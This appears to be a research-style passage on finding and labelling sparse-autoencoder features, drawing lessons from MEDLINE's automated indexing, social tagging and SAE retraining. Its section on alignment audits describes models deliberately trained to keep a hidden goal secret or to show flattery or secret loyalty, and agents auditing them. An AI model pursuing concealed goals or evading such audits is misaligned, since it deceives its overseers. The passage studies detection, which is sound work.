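A searcher can enter a text and see which features activate on it, instead of describing a feature. Lin (2025) explains how Neuronpedia does this in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*. One tool lists the features that activate most strongly on a custom text. A newer one shows the strongest features for each token, but searches only one dictionary at a time. In a demonstration with a text about Magna Carta, the feature that activated on the most tokens was labeled "historical references".

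Both tools also return features that have little to do with the subject, such as one that activates at the start of every text. Users can filter out features that activate too often, but this can also remove useful ones. In another demonstration, Lin looked for a feature that responds to words beginning with "z". Such a feature should be active more often than one for "zebra", so Lin loosened the filter, entered several z-words and found a candidate. It activated on all 427 z-words in a list of Scrabble words, but this result doesn't show whether it stays inactive on other words.

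Comparing two sets of texts makes the search more selective. Goodfire's tools include a function for finding the features that best distinguish one set of conversations from another. In the guide's example, one set has polite replies and the other has replies that sound like a pirate's. *MAxBench* (2026) scores every feature on how well it separates the two sets. It counts a feature as active above a chosen threshold and measures how well its activity matches the labels on the texts, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

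*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison between choosing features by label and by activation. It took concepts from the labels of existing features in Gemma 2 models and used GPT-4o mini to write texts that expressed each concept. It tested how well different methods could detect the concept in new texts, including some that lacked the concept but used a related word in another sense. Using the feature whose activations best separated a small set of labelled examples detected the concepts significantly better than using the feature that the label came from.

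The first method is like a perfect label search, because the query is the label itself and the search always returns the feature with that label. Its lower score suggests that many labels don't describe their features well enough for this use. But the comparison favours activation search in one respect, because the same language model wrote both the examples used to choose a feature and most of the texts used to test it.

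Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features with texts that people had already tagged. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users might tag a post "baseball" or "mlb". For each feature and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a certain tag. They then compared the predictions with the users' tags, using a version of this score:

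F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts correctly predicted to have the tag, FP is the number wrongly predicted to have it, and FN is the number that have the tag but were not predicted to. A feature needs both high precision and high recall to score well. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the formula to compare common tags with rare ones, and kept only the 50 best pairs of features and tags that also passed a test of the feature's effect on the output.

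When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened these features, the model wrote about the tagged subjects much more successfully than Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs in AxBench. The results were close to those of LoRA, a way to retrain a model that takes relatively little compute, but worse than those of simply asking the model to mention the subject. Better feature selection may not explain the whole improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 pairs, which excluded most of the difficult cases, and they chose a separate strength for each feature, while Wu and colleagues used the same strength for all.

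Another advantage for searchers is that the labels are words forum users chose for their own posts. But the method can only label features that match an existing tag, so it would miss most features for grammar or formatting.

Activation search depends on suitable examples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that finds features by comparing sets of prompts, and lists as a limitation that the prompts must already be sorted into groups. The examples may also differ in ways the searcher didn't intend. If the examples of informal style are pirate talk, which also mentions ships, the search might return a feature for sailing. A feature that is easy to recognise only by its effect on the output may activate on texts the searcher wouldn't think to include.

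People who have neither a word nor an example to search with can rank features by other information. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that lists how often each feature is active and how often the model makes mistakes when that feature is active. A researcher can start with the features linked to the most errors and read their activating texts. The researcher needs to know which of the model's answers were wrong, but not what the errors have in common.

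### Label search in model audits

In an alignment audit, people or AI agents look for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. Marks and colleagues set up a test audit in 2025 by training a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that later took the same test. The agent found the goal 13% of the time, and 42% when many copies worked in parallel and combined their findings.

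Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and "semantic search" were key to success. Here, "semantic search" means searching the model's training data, so its success isn't evidence that searching feature labels works. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. The result doesn't show how much label search contributed compared with other ways of examining the model.

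In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much each tool helped an agent. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the 50 strongest features at each token, and removed tokens where the features had no common theme. The agent then read what was left, but the tool didn't let it type a query.

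The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. One likely weakness of the SAE tool is that a general prompt may not activate any feature that reveals a secret loyalty. An agent that could search the labels for "loyalty" might do better, but it would first have to suspect a secret loyalty.

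Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. Agents sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a hypothesis. A feature search could therefore have high recall and still add little to an audit.

Another approach is to describe the activations directly instead of looking up labels for features. Anthropic (2026) trained one language model to write a description of an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used this system in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor can search these descriptions too, but their wording also comes from another model, so the vocabulary problem remains.

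### Measuring what a search misses

No published study appears to report the recall of feature search. If a dictionary has 12 features related to flattery and a list of ten results includes three of them, recall is 25% and precision is 30%. The difficult part is finding out that there are 12. A test could work like this:

1. Choose about 100 concepts, including grammatical patterns and effects on the output as well as subjects.
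2. For each concept, collect the features that any search method returns, and add a random sample of the others.
3. Have people judge which of these features are relevant from their activating texts and their effects on the output, with the labels hidden.
4. Ask several people who haven't seen the labels to search for each concept in their own words, and to write a few example texts.
5. Compare keyword search, embedding search, embedding search with aliases, and activation search on the same concepts.

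The judges in step 3 need different texts from those in step 4. If the same texts both define the relevant features and serve as the query, activation search will seem better than it is. Without the random sample, a feature that every method misses would never count as relevant, and recall would look too high. A small sample will rarely include such a feature, so the researchers could also train a model with a known behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and identify the features that change most.

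If a search succeeds when it finds at least one relevant feature, testing 100 concepts with one search each would give a success rate with a standard error of up to five percentage points. But several people should search for each concept, because one person's wording may happen to match the label. Comparing their results would show how much success depends on the choice of words.

The researchers should then sort the failures by cause. Adding an alias can help when the searcher and the labeller used different words for the same thing, but a label that leaves out an aspect of the feature needs to be improved. When many features share a label, searchers need a way to tell them apart. When the dictionary has no suitable feature, researchers may have to train another SAE.

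## What happened when MEDLINE handed its indexing to software?

Since April 2022, software has assigned the index terms for all new articles in MEDLINE, and people check only some of the results. Indexing now takes about a day instead of months. The first fully automatic system often left out important concepts. Its replacement agrees with human indexers about as closely as they have with each other, but it still misses many terms they would assign.

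### From suggestions to full automation

The National Library of Medicine called its original software the Medical Text Indexer (MTI). MTI's two successors are MTIA and MTIX.

| From | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | MTI suggests terms | Indexers read each article and choose its terms |
| 2011 | MTI also indexes selected journals first | Indexers correct and complete those records |
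| April 2022 | MTIA indexes every new record, mainly by rules | Curators check selected records |
| April 2024 | MTIX does the same by machine learning | Curators check about a third of the records |

At first, indexers were free to ignore the suggestions. According to *12 years on*, indexers consulted them for about 16% of articles in 2002 and 62% in 2014. The library paid its contract indexers by the article, so the suggestions presumably saved most of them time, although some experienced indexers worked faster without them. The 2011 scheme began with 14 journals in which the software did especially well, and grew to 230 by 2014. The library tried full automation on a few journals in 2019 and announced in *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2021) that all the others would follow.

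The National Library of Medicine automated MEDLINE's indexing because it could not keep up. MEDLINE added about 734,000 indexed articles in 2013 and 1.28 million in 2023. The library reports that articles indexed entirely by people took an average of 145 days to be indexed in fiscal year 2021. In a talk (National Library of Medicine, 2024), Alex Sticco, who leads the library's automation team, puts the peak backlog at more than 850,000 articles. Any comparison with human indexing should allow for this delay, because a search by index term can't find an article that hasn't been indexed yet.

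### How the rule-based indexer chose terms

*12 years on* describes how MTI chose terms for an article:

1. It looked for medical concepts in the title and abstract and converted each one to the closest MeSH term.
2. It found similar articles that MEDLINE had already indexed and collected their terms.
3. For twelve common check tags, such as "Female" and "Middle Aged", it used a machine-learning program trained on the previous three years of indexing.
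4. It combined all these candidates and ranked them.
5. It applied rules that added or removed particular terms.

People wrote hundreds of such rules over the years, mostly in response to indexers' complaints. For example, the word "patients" normally led to the term "Humans", but a rule blocked this for veterinary journals.

The library measured the software against human indexing. Between 2007 and 2014, the software's precision (the share of its terms that the human indexer had also chosen) rose from 30% to 60%. Its recall (the share of the human indexer's terms that it found) rose only from 52% to 56%, so the software improved mainly by leaving out wrong terms.

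*12 years on* also reports the software's consistency with human indexers by Hooper's measure, which was 40.9% for all journals and 54.0% for the selected ones. Funk and Reid had found 55.4% between human indexers. The software's figures are not further evidence, because they repeat the precision and recall results in another form. For two lists of terms, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is the same as Rolling's measure. The 2014 F1 scores of 58.1% for all journals and 70.2% for the selected ones convert to 40.9% and 54.1% by Hooper's measure, almost exactly the consistency figures in the paper.

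The 54.0% for selected journals doesn't show that the software was as consistent as a person. The library had picked those journals because the software did well on them, and the indexers of those journals started from the software's list of terms and corrected it. An indexer who starts from a list will probably keep some terms they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

Part of the remaining gap arose because indexers used the full text, while the software had only the title and abstract. The library examined the check tags that the software missed most often and found that it missed them mainly because the facts appeared only in the full text, usually in the methods section. For example, one abstract mentioned only "rats", but the full text described male Sprague-Dawley rats. An indexer would assign "Male", "Rats" and "Rats, Sprague-Dawley", but the abstract supports only "Rats". Publishers'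 licences still prevent the library from processing the full text of most articles.

### What auditors found in the automatic records

*Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) directly checked whether articles' main subjects were in the records produced by MTIA, the rule-based system that took over in 2022. Agreement with human indexers doesn't show this. The sample was 50 random records from each of 20 days in February and March 2023, excluding any that a curator had reviewed. Removing duplicates left 998 records.

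Working separately, two librarians read each record's title and abstract and wrote down the main concepts before seeing the software's terms. They then judged whether those terms covered the concepts. They set aside 287 records that had too little information or fell outside clinical health, and assessed the other 711.

| Result | Records | Share of 711 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concepts adequately covered | 377 | 53.0% |
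| An important concept missing | 307 | 43.2% |
| A broad term used where a more exact one existed | 68 | 9.6% |
| A subheading attached to the wrong term | 17 | 2.4% |

Some records had more than one fault, so the last three rows add up to more than the 334 faulty records.

A record failed this test if even one main concept was missing, so the software could have covered most of the main concepts while nearly half of its records failed. For example, if each article had three main concepts and the software covered each one 81% of the time, independently of the others, 53% of the records would cover all three (0.81³).

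The study also didn't assess human-indexed records for comparison. Human indexers often disagree about which concepts to include, so some of their records would probably have failed too, but nobody knows how many. The two librarians weren't trained indexers, and Amar-Zifkin and colleagues didn't check whether they had written down the same concepts for each record. But judging from titles and abstracts was lenient, because it missed topics that appeared only in the full text.

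The wrong terms show how the software worked. One article described an educational video about chronic urticaria, a skin condition it abbreviated as "CU". The software assigned the term "Copper", whose chemical symbol is Cu, and no term about education. It also assigned "Neoplasms", the MeSH term for cancers, as a major topic of a study of patients without cancer.

In another error, the software gave the term "Infant, Newborn" to a study of undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia, probably because it drew on similar articles. MEDLINE had 275 records about undernutrition in Ethiopian infants and only 26 about older adults, so most of the nearest matches would have been about infants. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues warn that such errors will become more common if automatically indexed records become the basis for indexing later ones.

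*Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* measures wrong terms more systematically, but for a single heading, "Malus", the botanical name for apple trees. Software had assigned it to 1,705 records without human review, and 135 of them (7.9%) weren't about apples. In 80 of these, "apple" was part of a figure of speech, such as "bad apples". In another 50 it was part of a name, most often the company Apple's. The study looked only at records that had the heading, so it couldn't show how many articles about apples lacked it.

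A wrong term usually adds an irrelevant result that a searcher can skip, but a missing term can hide an article, as Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) found in *Filtering failure*. Medical reviewers often remove animal research with a filter that drops any record that has an animal term but not "Humans". If the software gives a clinical trial an animal term and leaves out "Humans", the filter hides the trial from the reviewer.

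Askin and colleagues examined records from 2021 and 2022 that the filter had dropped, and counted those that were really about people:

| How the record was indexed | Records dropped | Human studies among them | Clinical randomised trials in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software only | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.4%) |
| By software, then a curator | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.2%) |
| By people only | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.2%) |

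For clinical trials, the error rate with software alone was nearly seven times the human rate. In 32 of the 205 cases, the abstract had only mentioned earlier work on animals. The software matched words about animals that human indexers could tell were background, and none of the human errors had this cause. Records reviewed by a curator had an error rate close to the human rate, but curators didn't choose their records at random, so the review may not explain the whole difference.

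### The machine-learning system

The library trained MTIX on millions of articles published between 2007 and 2022 instead of giving it a hand-written list of trigger words. MTIX uses an article's title, abstract, journal and dates to estimate how likely each MeSH term is to apply. NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) explains that the software can recognise "hip fractures" in a phrase like "fractures of the femur and hip".

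The library compared both systems with human indexing on a large set of articles:

| Measure | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74% | 76% |
| Recall | 49% | 72% |
| F1, all terms | 58% | 74% |
| F1, check tags | 62% | 87% |
| F1, publication types | 67% | 88% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in recall, where the older software had made little progress. An F1 of 74% is about 59% by Hooper's measure, slightly more than Funk and Reid found between human indexers. The two figures cover somewhat different kinds of term, so this doesn't prove that MTIX is more consistent than people. The library also trained MTIX to reproduce its indexers' choices, an advantage that a second human indexer wouldn't have.

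Human indexing is an imperfect standard, so the library also asked indexers to review the differences between MTIX's terms and the human-assigned terms for 185 articles indexed in 2022. According to *MEDLINE Indexing Update* (Sticco, 2024), they could rate an extra term from MTIX as wrong, as acceptable but less exact or less important, or as equal to or better than the original indexing. They could rate a missing term as a real omission or as one the original indexer had been wrong to include.

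Indexers judged almost two-thirds of the extra terms to be as good as the original or better, and only 12% to be truly wrong. But almost two-thirds of the missing terms were real omissions. Counting the equal or better terms as correct raised precision from 72% to 88%, but recall only from 67% to 69%. If MTIX missed a third of the human terms and about two-thirds of those were real omissions, then roughly a fifth of the indexers' terms were wrongly left out.

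This check probably underestimates both error rates, because the indexers reviewed only the terms on which MTIX and the original indexer differed. They would have missed any wrong term that both had assigned and any topic that both had overlooked.

Outside tests of MTIX are few but mostly favourable. Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026), in *Still a filtering failure?*, repeated their study on records from the system's first months. Only 25 of the 2,285 records that the filter dropped (1.1%) were human studies, half the rate they had found for human indexers. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different articles. In the study of "Malus", all 82 records from MTIX were correct. At the 5% error rate typical of articles from 2022 to 2024, the chance of getting all 82 right would be about 1.5%. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical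 Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, attribute the 135 wrong records to MTIX, but the original study shows that they came from earlier software.

Both tests concern a narrow set of terms, and it is still unknown whether MTIX covers an article's main concepts. Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026), in *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, describe a repeat of the 2023 audit for the new system, this time with the librarians agreeing on the concepts first, but they haven't yet reported results. Giustini and colleagues reviewed 64 publications, 42 of them by the library's own researchers, and concluded that MTIX is much better than its predecessors but not yet fully equal to human indexing.

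MTIX does less well on some age groups, including newborns, adolescents and people over 80, probably because abstracts often don't give exact ages. It also can't learn a new MeSH term without many examples, and the library no longer indexes enough articles by hand to supply them. At launch, the library planned to handle new terms with word matching and rules, much as MTIA had.

Curators don't remove all of these errors. Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026), in *Characterizing curation*, followed 25,439 records after they entered PubMed, the library's public search site. Curators later reviewed 1,084 of the automatically indexed records and changed the terms in 23% of those. Askin and colleagues report that curators are told to leave a term unless they are sure it is wrong, and generally don't add missing terms outside a narrow set. Curation therefore does more to correct wrong terms than to add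 missing ones, which are the larger problem for MTIX.

### Language models as indexers

MTIX combines an older type of neural network with two versions of BiomedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from February 28, 2024 NLM Office Hours* (2024). The library hasn't published how much each part contributes, so the gain over MTIA can't be credited to the language models alone.

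ZBW, the German economics library, had less success in its first trials of a language model. Its automatic service combines four older machine-learning and word-matching methods and averages an F1 of about 0.6 against human indexing. By April 2024 it had added terms to roughly 1.6 million records. Kasprzik (2024), in *The Automation of Subject Indexing at ZBW*, reports that further training an openly available language model on the library's records didn't necessarily bring a significant improvement, and attributes this to the training data, which were comparatively few and varied. MTIX had millions of examples, so a library with a smaller collection shouldn't expect the same gain from the same approach.

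In both cases, the library trained a model to choose terms from a fixed vocabulary, using records that people had already indexed. An explainer usually has neither a fixed vocabulary nor reliable examples. The models in these trials are also much weaker than current ones. The results are therefore poor evidence of how accurate an explainer will be. The kinds of error are more likely to carry over to explainers, because they depend on what the labeller reads and how people check the result.

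### What carries over to feature labels

Nobody appears to have audited feature labels in the way that librarians audited MEDLINE, so most of what follows is inferred from indexing.

A labeller that sees only part of an item can only guess the rest, however capable it is. MTIX can often predict a topic that appears only in the full text, because articles with similar abstracts usually discuss it, but these predictions will be wrong for unusual articles. An explainer that has seen only a feature's strongest activations may likewise assume that the feature does what similar features usually do, and so be wrong about the unusual features that an auditor most wants to understand.

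More varied evidence may therefore help more than a stronger explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues' experiments on features give this some support, since a new draw of examples changed detection scores far more than a new explainer did. Adding evidence doesn't always help. Although ZBW's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.55 when the software received authors' keywords as well as titles, Kasprzik notes that full texts don't always improve on shorter ones, partly because they are less concise. Paulo and colleagues found that examples from a feature's whole range made some labels too broad. It may work better to choose a few examples that each add something different, such as a weak activation, a near miss and a sample of the feature's effect on the output.

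Copying from similar items carries a different risk, because the result looks plausible. "Infant, Newborn" is a sensible term for most articles on undernutrition in Ethiopia. A program that copied a feature's label from its nearest neighbours would make the same kind of error whenever the feature differed from most of them. The feature sharding that Zhang and Wang measured suggests that this could happen often. Errors could also build up if labels from a trained labeller, such as Meng and colleagues' model, were used to train the next one. Inherited errors would look better supported each time, although nobody had rechecked them. To prevent this, researchers could train only on labels that someone had tested against the feature itself.

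Omissions are the hardest errors to detect, because agreement figures count only what at least one labeller wrote down. If two explainers both write "the word 'progress'" for the feature that promotes "whilst", they agree perfectly, yet both have left out the feature's effect. Human review may not help much either. Someone who reads that label beside a list of sentences containing the word will probably approve it, much as MEDLINE's curators leave most terms unchanged.

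The 2023 audit suggests a better method. Reviewers would study a random sample of features without seeing the labels, test what each feature does to the output, and write down its main aspects. They would then see the label and record what it leaves out. ZBW's reviewers rate each term separately and then the whole set, because every term can be right while the set still misses part of the subject. Reviewers could likewise rate a feature's label separately for accuracy and completeness.

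An average can also hide a complete failure on a rare subject. Askin and colleagues cite a study that found MTIA had never assigned the term for intersex people, although about 100 records should have had it. A hundred missing terms have no visible effect on overall recall in a database that grows by more than a million articles a year, but anyone searching by that term would have found none of those articles. The labels for a dictionary of 65,000 features could fail in the same way on the few dozen features that concern deception or self-harm. To check those labels, researchers would have to find the features by some method other than searching the labels.

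## Do labels become less reliable over time?

A label can become less reliable even if nobody edits it. People may begin to use its words differently, or researchers may retrain the SAE and get different features. A new explainer may also describe an unchanged feature in another way. For features, the best evidence concerns retraining. In one experiment, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting values shared 42% of their features. Evidence about changes in wording comes mainly from a website where people tagged web pages.

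### Tags on one page and across a whole site

Del.icio.us let users bookmark web pages and tag them with any words they liked. Golder and Huberman (2006), in *Usage patterns of collaborative tagging systems*, studied 212 popular pages that users had bookmarked 19,422 times. They found that after about the first 100 bookmarks, each tag's share of a page's tags usually stayed nearly constant. Robu, Halpin and Shepherd also studied del.icio.us and found that tag frequencies on most pages settled into a pattern with a few very common tags and many rare ones.

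Golder and Huberman explain this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Each colour's share soon settles, because every new ball is a smaller part of the total. Once the urn holds 100 balls, one more changes the shares by less than a percentage point. But the final shares are random, so the urn might settle at 20% red in one run and 70% red in the next.

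A stable mix of tags on a web page doesn't show that the tags are right, because later users may have copied whatever the first few chose. Del.icio.us made copying easy by showing users the page's most common tags. Copying can't fully explain the stability, though, because the shares of less common tags, which the site didn't show, also settled. Golder and Huberman suggest that users with similar backgrounds also tended to describe a page in similar ways.

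Chi and Mytkowicz (2008), in *Understanding the Efficiency of Social Tagging Systems using Information Theory*, examined nearly 10 million pages on the same site and found that tags became less informative over time. They measured this with entropy. H(D) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which document a bookmark refers to. H(D|T) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning one of the bookmark's tags. The difference is the mutual information, or how much a tag tells a reader about the document:

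I(T;D) = H(D) − H(D|T) = H(T) − H(T|D)

McCann's descriptive resolution is the same quantity for features and their labels.

H(D|T) rose throughout the period, but this is weak evidence that tagging got worse, because the site was growing. Suppose a site has four equally popular pages and two tags that each cover a different half of them. If the site doubles to eight pages and each tag still covers half, H(D|T) rises from 1 bit to 2, but a tag still supplies 1 bit of information about which page it is on. The steep fall in I(T;D) is stronger evidence that tagging got worse.

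Tags can become less informative across a site even if no page's tags change. In an invented example, four equally popular pages each have one tag, respectively "cats", "maps", "chess" and "soup". Users then add twelve more pages, just as popular, and tag them all "web".

| Measure | 4 pages | 16 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before learning the tag | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Uncertainty after learning the tag | 0 bits | 2.69 bits |
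| Information from the tag | 2 bits | 1.31 bits |

The original tags are as accurate as before, but most bookmarks now have a tag that fits twelve pages. Golder and Huberman's finding about single pages and Chi and Mytkowicz's finding about the whole site can therefore both be true.

Some of the measured decline may come from pages collecting more bookmarks over time. Chi and Mytkowicz found that H(T|D), the uncertainty about the tag once the page is known, also rose. A page with one bookmark and one tag has no such uncertainty, but it gains some as more people tag it. I(T;D) could therefore fall as new pages collect bookmarks, even if people tag as carefully as before. The paper doesn't separate this effect from a real decline.

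Chi and Mytkowicz suspect that suggesting popular tags made the problem worse by reducing the variety of tags, H(T). They recommend asking users for tags that aren't on the popular list. Their data don't test this explanation, and the rise in H(T|D) fits it poorly, because suggesting a page's own most common tags should make people agree more about that page and so lower H(T|D). Suggestions could raise or lower I(T;D), depending on whether they reduce H(T|D) or H(T) more.

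As researchers add more dictionaries to a public site, feature labels could lose information in the same way tags do. A label that once fit only one feature might later fit fifty, even though it still describes the first accurately. An explainer that chooses from a list of popular labels might speed this up, unless it is also instructed to state what the popular label leaves out. Both points are inferences from tagging.

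### New, renamed and divided terms

The right words for an item can also change while the item stays the same. Golder and Huberman describe a page on which the tag "ajax" suddenly became common after the word came to stand for a set of web technologies that previously had no shared name. An explainer trained before such a word spread would have to describe a matching feature in a roundabout way, and someone who searched for the new word might miss the feature.

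New distinctions cause more trouble than new names. One user in the study first used a certain tag at about the 2,200th bookmark. If the tag marked a distinction the user had only just noticed, it probably fit some of the earlier bookmarks too, but a search by that tag would find none of them. Golder and Huberman note that the user could go back and add the tag, but would have to reconsider all 2,200 bookmarks.

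The same difference between renaming and dividing applies to thesaurus terms. When editors rename a term, they can keep the old name as an entry term, and a program can replace it in every record. But if they divide "cold resistance" into "frost resistance" and "chilling resistance", a program can't tell from the old term alone which new one a record needs. The editors can have people reindex the old records, or they can add a history note telling searchers which term covered the subject before a certain date. MeSH records this in a field called "Previous Indexing". Searchers who use both the old term and the new one will find the older items, along with some irrelevant ones.

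Dividing a label is easier for features than for books. To divide "plural nouns", an explainer would have to go back to the activating texts of all 101 features with that label, which would cost about two cents at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported. Finding every paper, filter and monitoring tool that relied on the old label would be harder.

### Do retrained SAEs contain the same features?

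A finished SAE doesn't change, so feature 4,127 will activate on the same texts next year as long as the model also stays the same. But researchers train new SAEs whenever they have a new model or a better design. If the features don't recur, researchers have to repeat the labelling each time, as Song and colleagues point out in the 2025 preprint of their paper.

Features come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. The published version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), first pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, and then averages the similarity of the pairs:

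consistency = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of pairs, aᵢ is the direction of a feature in one SAE, and bᵢ is the direction of its partner. An algorithm chooses the pairs that make the average as high as possible. Suppose each SAE has two features, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.8, so the consistency is 0.8.

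Song and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on one layer of Pythia-160M, training each one three times with 16,384 features. TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, had the highest consistency, about 0.80. For each design, they picked the settings that gave the highest consistency, so SAEs trained with other settings may well score lower.

A consistency of 0.80 is an average similarity and doesn't mean that 80% of the features recurred. For two TopK SAEs, a language model's ratings of how similar the paired labels were, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell as the features became less alike:

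| Similarity of the two features | Average rating of their labels | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58–1.00 | 8.3 | 83.3% |
| 0.34–0.58 | 4.1 | 8.7% |
| 0.20–0.34 | 3.3 | 6.0% |
| 0.11–0.20 | 2.2 | 1.9% |
| 0.07–0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2% |

About five in six features fall in the top row, where the labels are very similar. For the rest, the average rating is about 3.6, so a label from one SAE would often be wrong for the paired feature in the other. The ratings cover only 20 pairs per row. The top row also spans a wide range of similarity, and labels near the lower end may match less well than the row's average.

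Rare features were the least stable. Those that activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Song and colleagues warn that consistency scores could lead researchers to neglect features for rare but important subjects, such as minority groups or less common languages. The instability also affects safety auditors interested in rare behaviour, because labels for rare features are the least likely to carry over to a new SAE.

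Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test. They matched features once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine, about 35% of the features in each SAE still appeared in none of the others.

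The 42% and the 0.80 measure different things, and the SAEs differed in size and in where they attached to the model. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable than the older ReLU design, while Song and colleagues found it more stable. Different settings may explain these conflicting results, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the safest course is to train an SAE at least twice and measure the overlap, rather than rely on a particular design.

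Song and colleagues do prove that two TopK SAEs must find the same features under ideal conditions. The SAEs must rebuild the activations perfectly, no two sparse codes may produce the same activation, and the data must include enough combinations of features. The proof uses this many examples, where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once:

k × (number of ways to choose k features from m)²

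The proof requires 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active at once, and more than 10²⁴ for 16,384 features with three active. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the proof can't guarantee stability for a real language model, and Song and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### When a feature has no counterpart

Some features that appear in only one SAE still have accurate labels. In one example from Paulo and Belrose, a feature labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE was labelled as characters inside longer words, mostly in languages other than English. On average, though, features that recurred in more SAEs had higher-scoring labels.

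An experiment by Song and colleagues with artificial data suggests one reason. The data came from 80 known features, and the SAEs had room for 160. The SAEs' features matched the known ones closely, at 0.95, but features from different SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Several features in an SAE could closely match the same known feature, and separate training runs produced different ones. The labels for both SAEs could therefore be accurate, even though a researcher couldn't copy them from one to the other.

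Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next word. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text rather than to meaning. As groups, however, they covered much the same directions in every run. Similarly, if two surveyors divided the same field into different plots, a label for the whole field would fit both maps, but a label for a single plot would not. Labels for groups of related features may therefore last longer than labels for individual unstable features.

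To reuse labels after retraining, a researcher could copy them only between closely matched features and then test each copied label on texts that activate the new feature. For Paulo and Belrose's pair of SAEs, this would mean copying about 13,800 labels and writing 19,000 new ones. This would save little money, because labels are cheap to write, but it would let people keep using familiar labels wherever they still apply.

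Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They think this probably helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. Labels copied within Gemma Scope may therefore seem more transferable than labels copied between SAEs with different seeds.

### The same meaning in another script

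A label can also fail when someone applies it to different texts, even if nothing else has changed. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. "The cat is sleeping" is "Mačka spava" in Latin script and "Мачка спава" in Cyrillic. Fixed rules convert one script into the other, so the words and meaning stay the same. This tests how widely a label applies, not whether it becomes less reliable over time.

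Karne first compared the sets of features that activated on the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings. The average overlap was 0.39 by the Jaccard index (another name for Hooper's measure), compared with 0.13 for a random baseline. For two sets of 100 features each, 0.39 means about 56 shared features and 0.13 means about 23. Many features therefore seem to follow meaning across languages.

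Features whose labels described a meaning detected that meaning less reliably than the labels suggested. They missed it in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. They also missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, and the gap between languages grew in later layers.

Nothing in the labels indicated these failures. Karne concludes that labels describe how a feature behaves in the languages and scripts the model saw most in training, rather than the concept itself. A label such as "requests for medical advice" might be accurate when a company first uses a monitor with English speakers, and become unreliable when the service opens in Serbia. A scope note could list the tested languages and scripts, so users would know when to test again.

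### If researchers return to neurons

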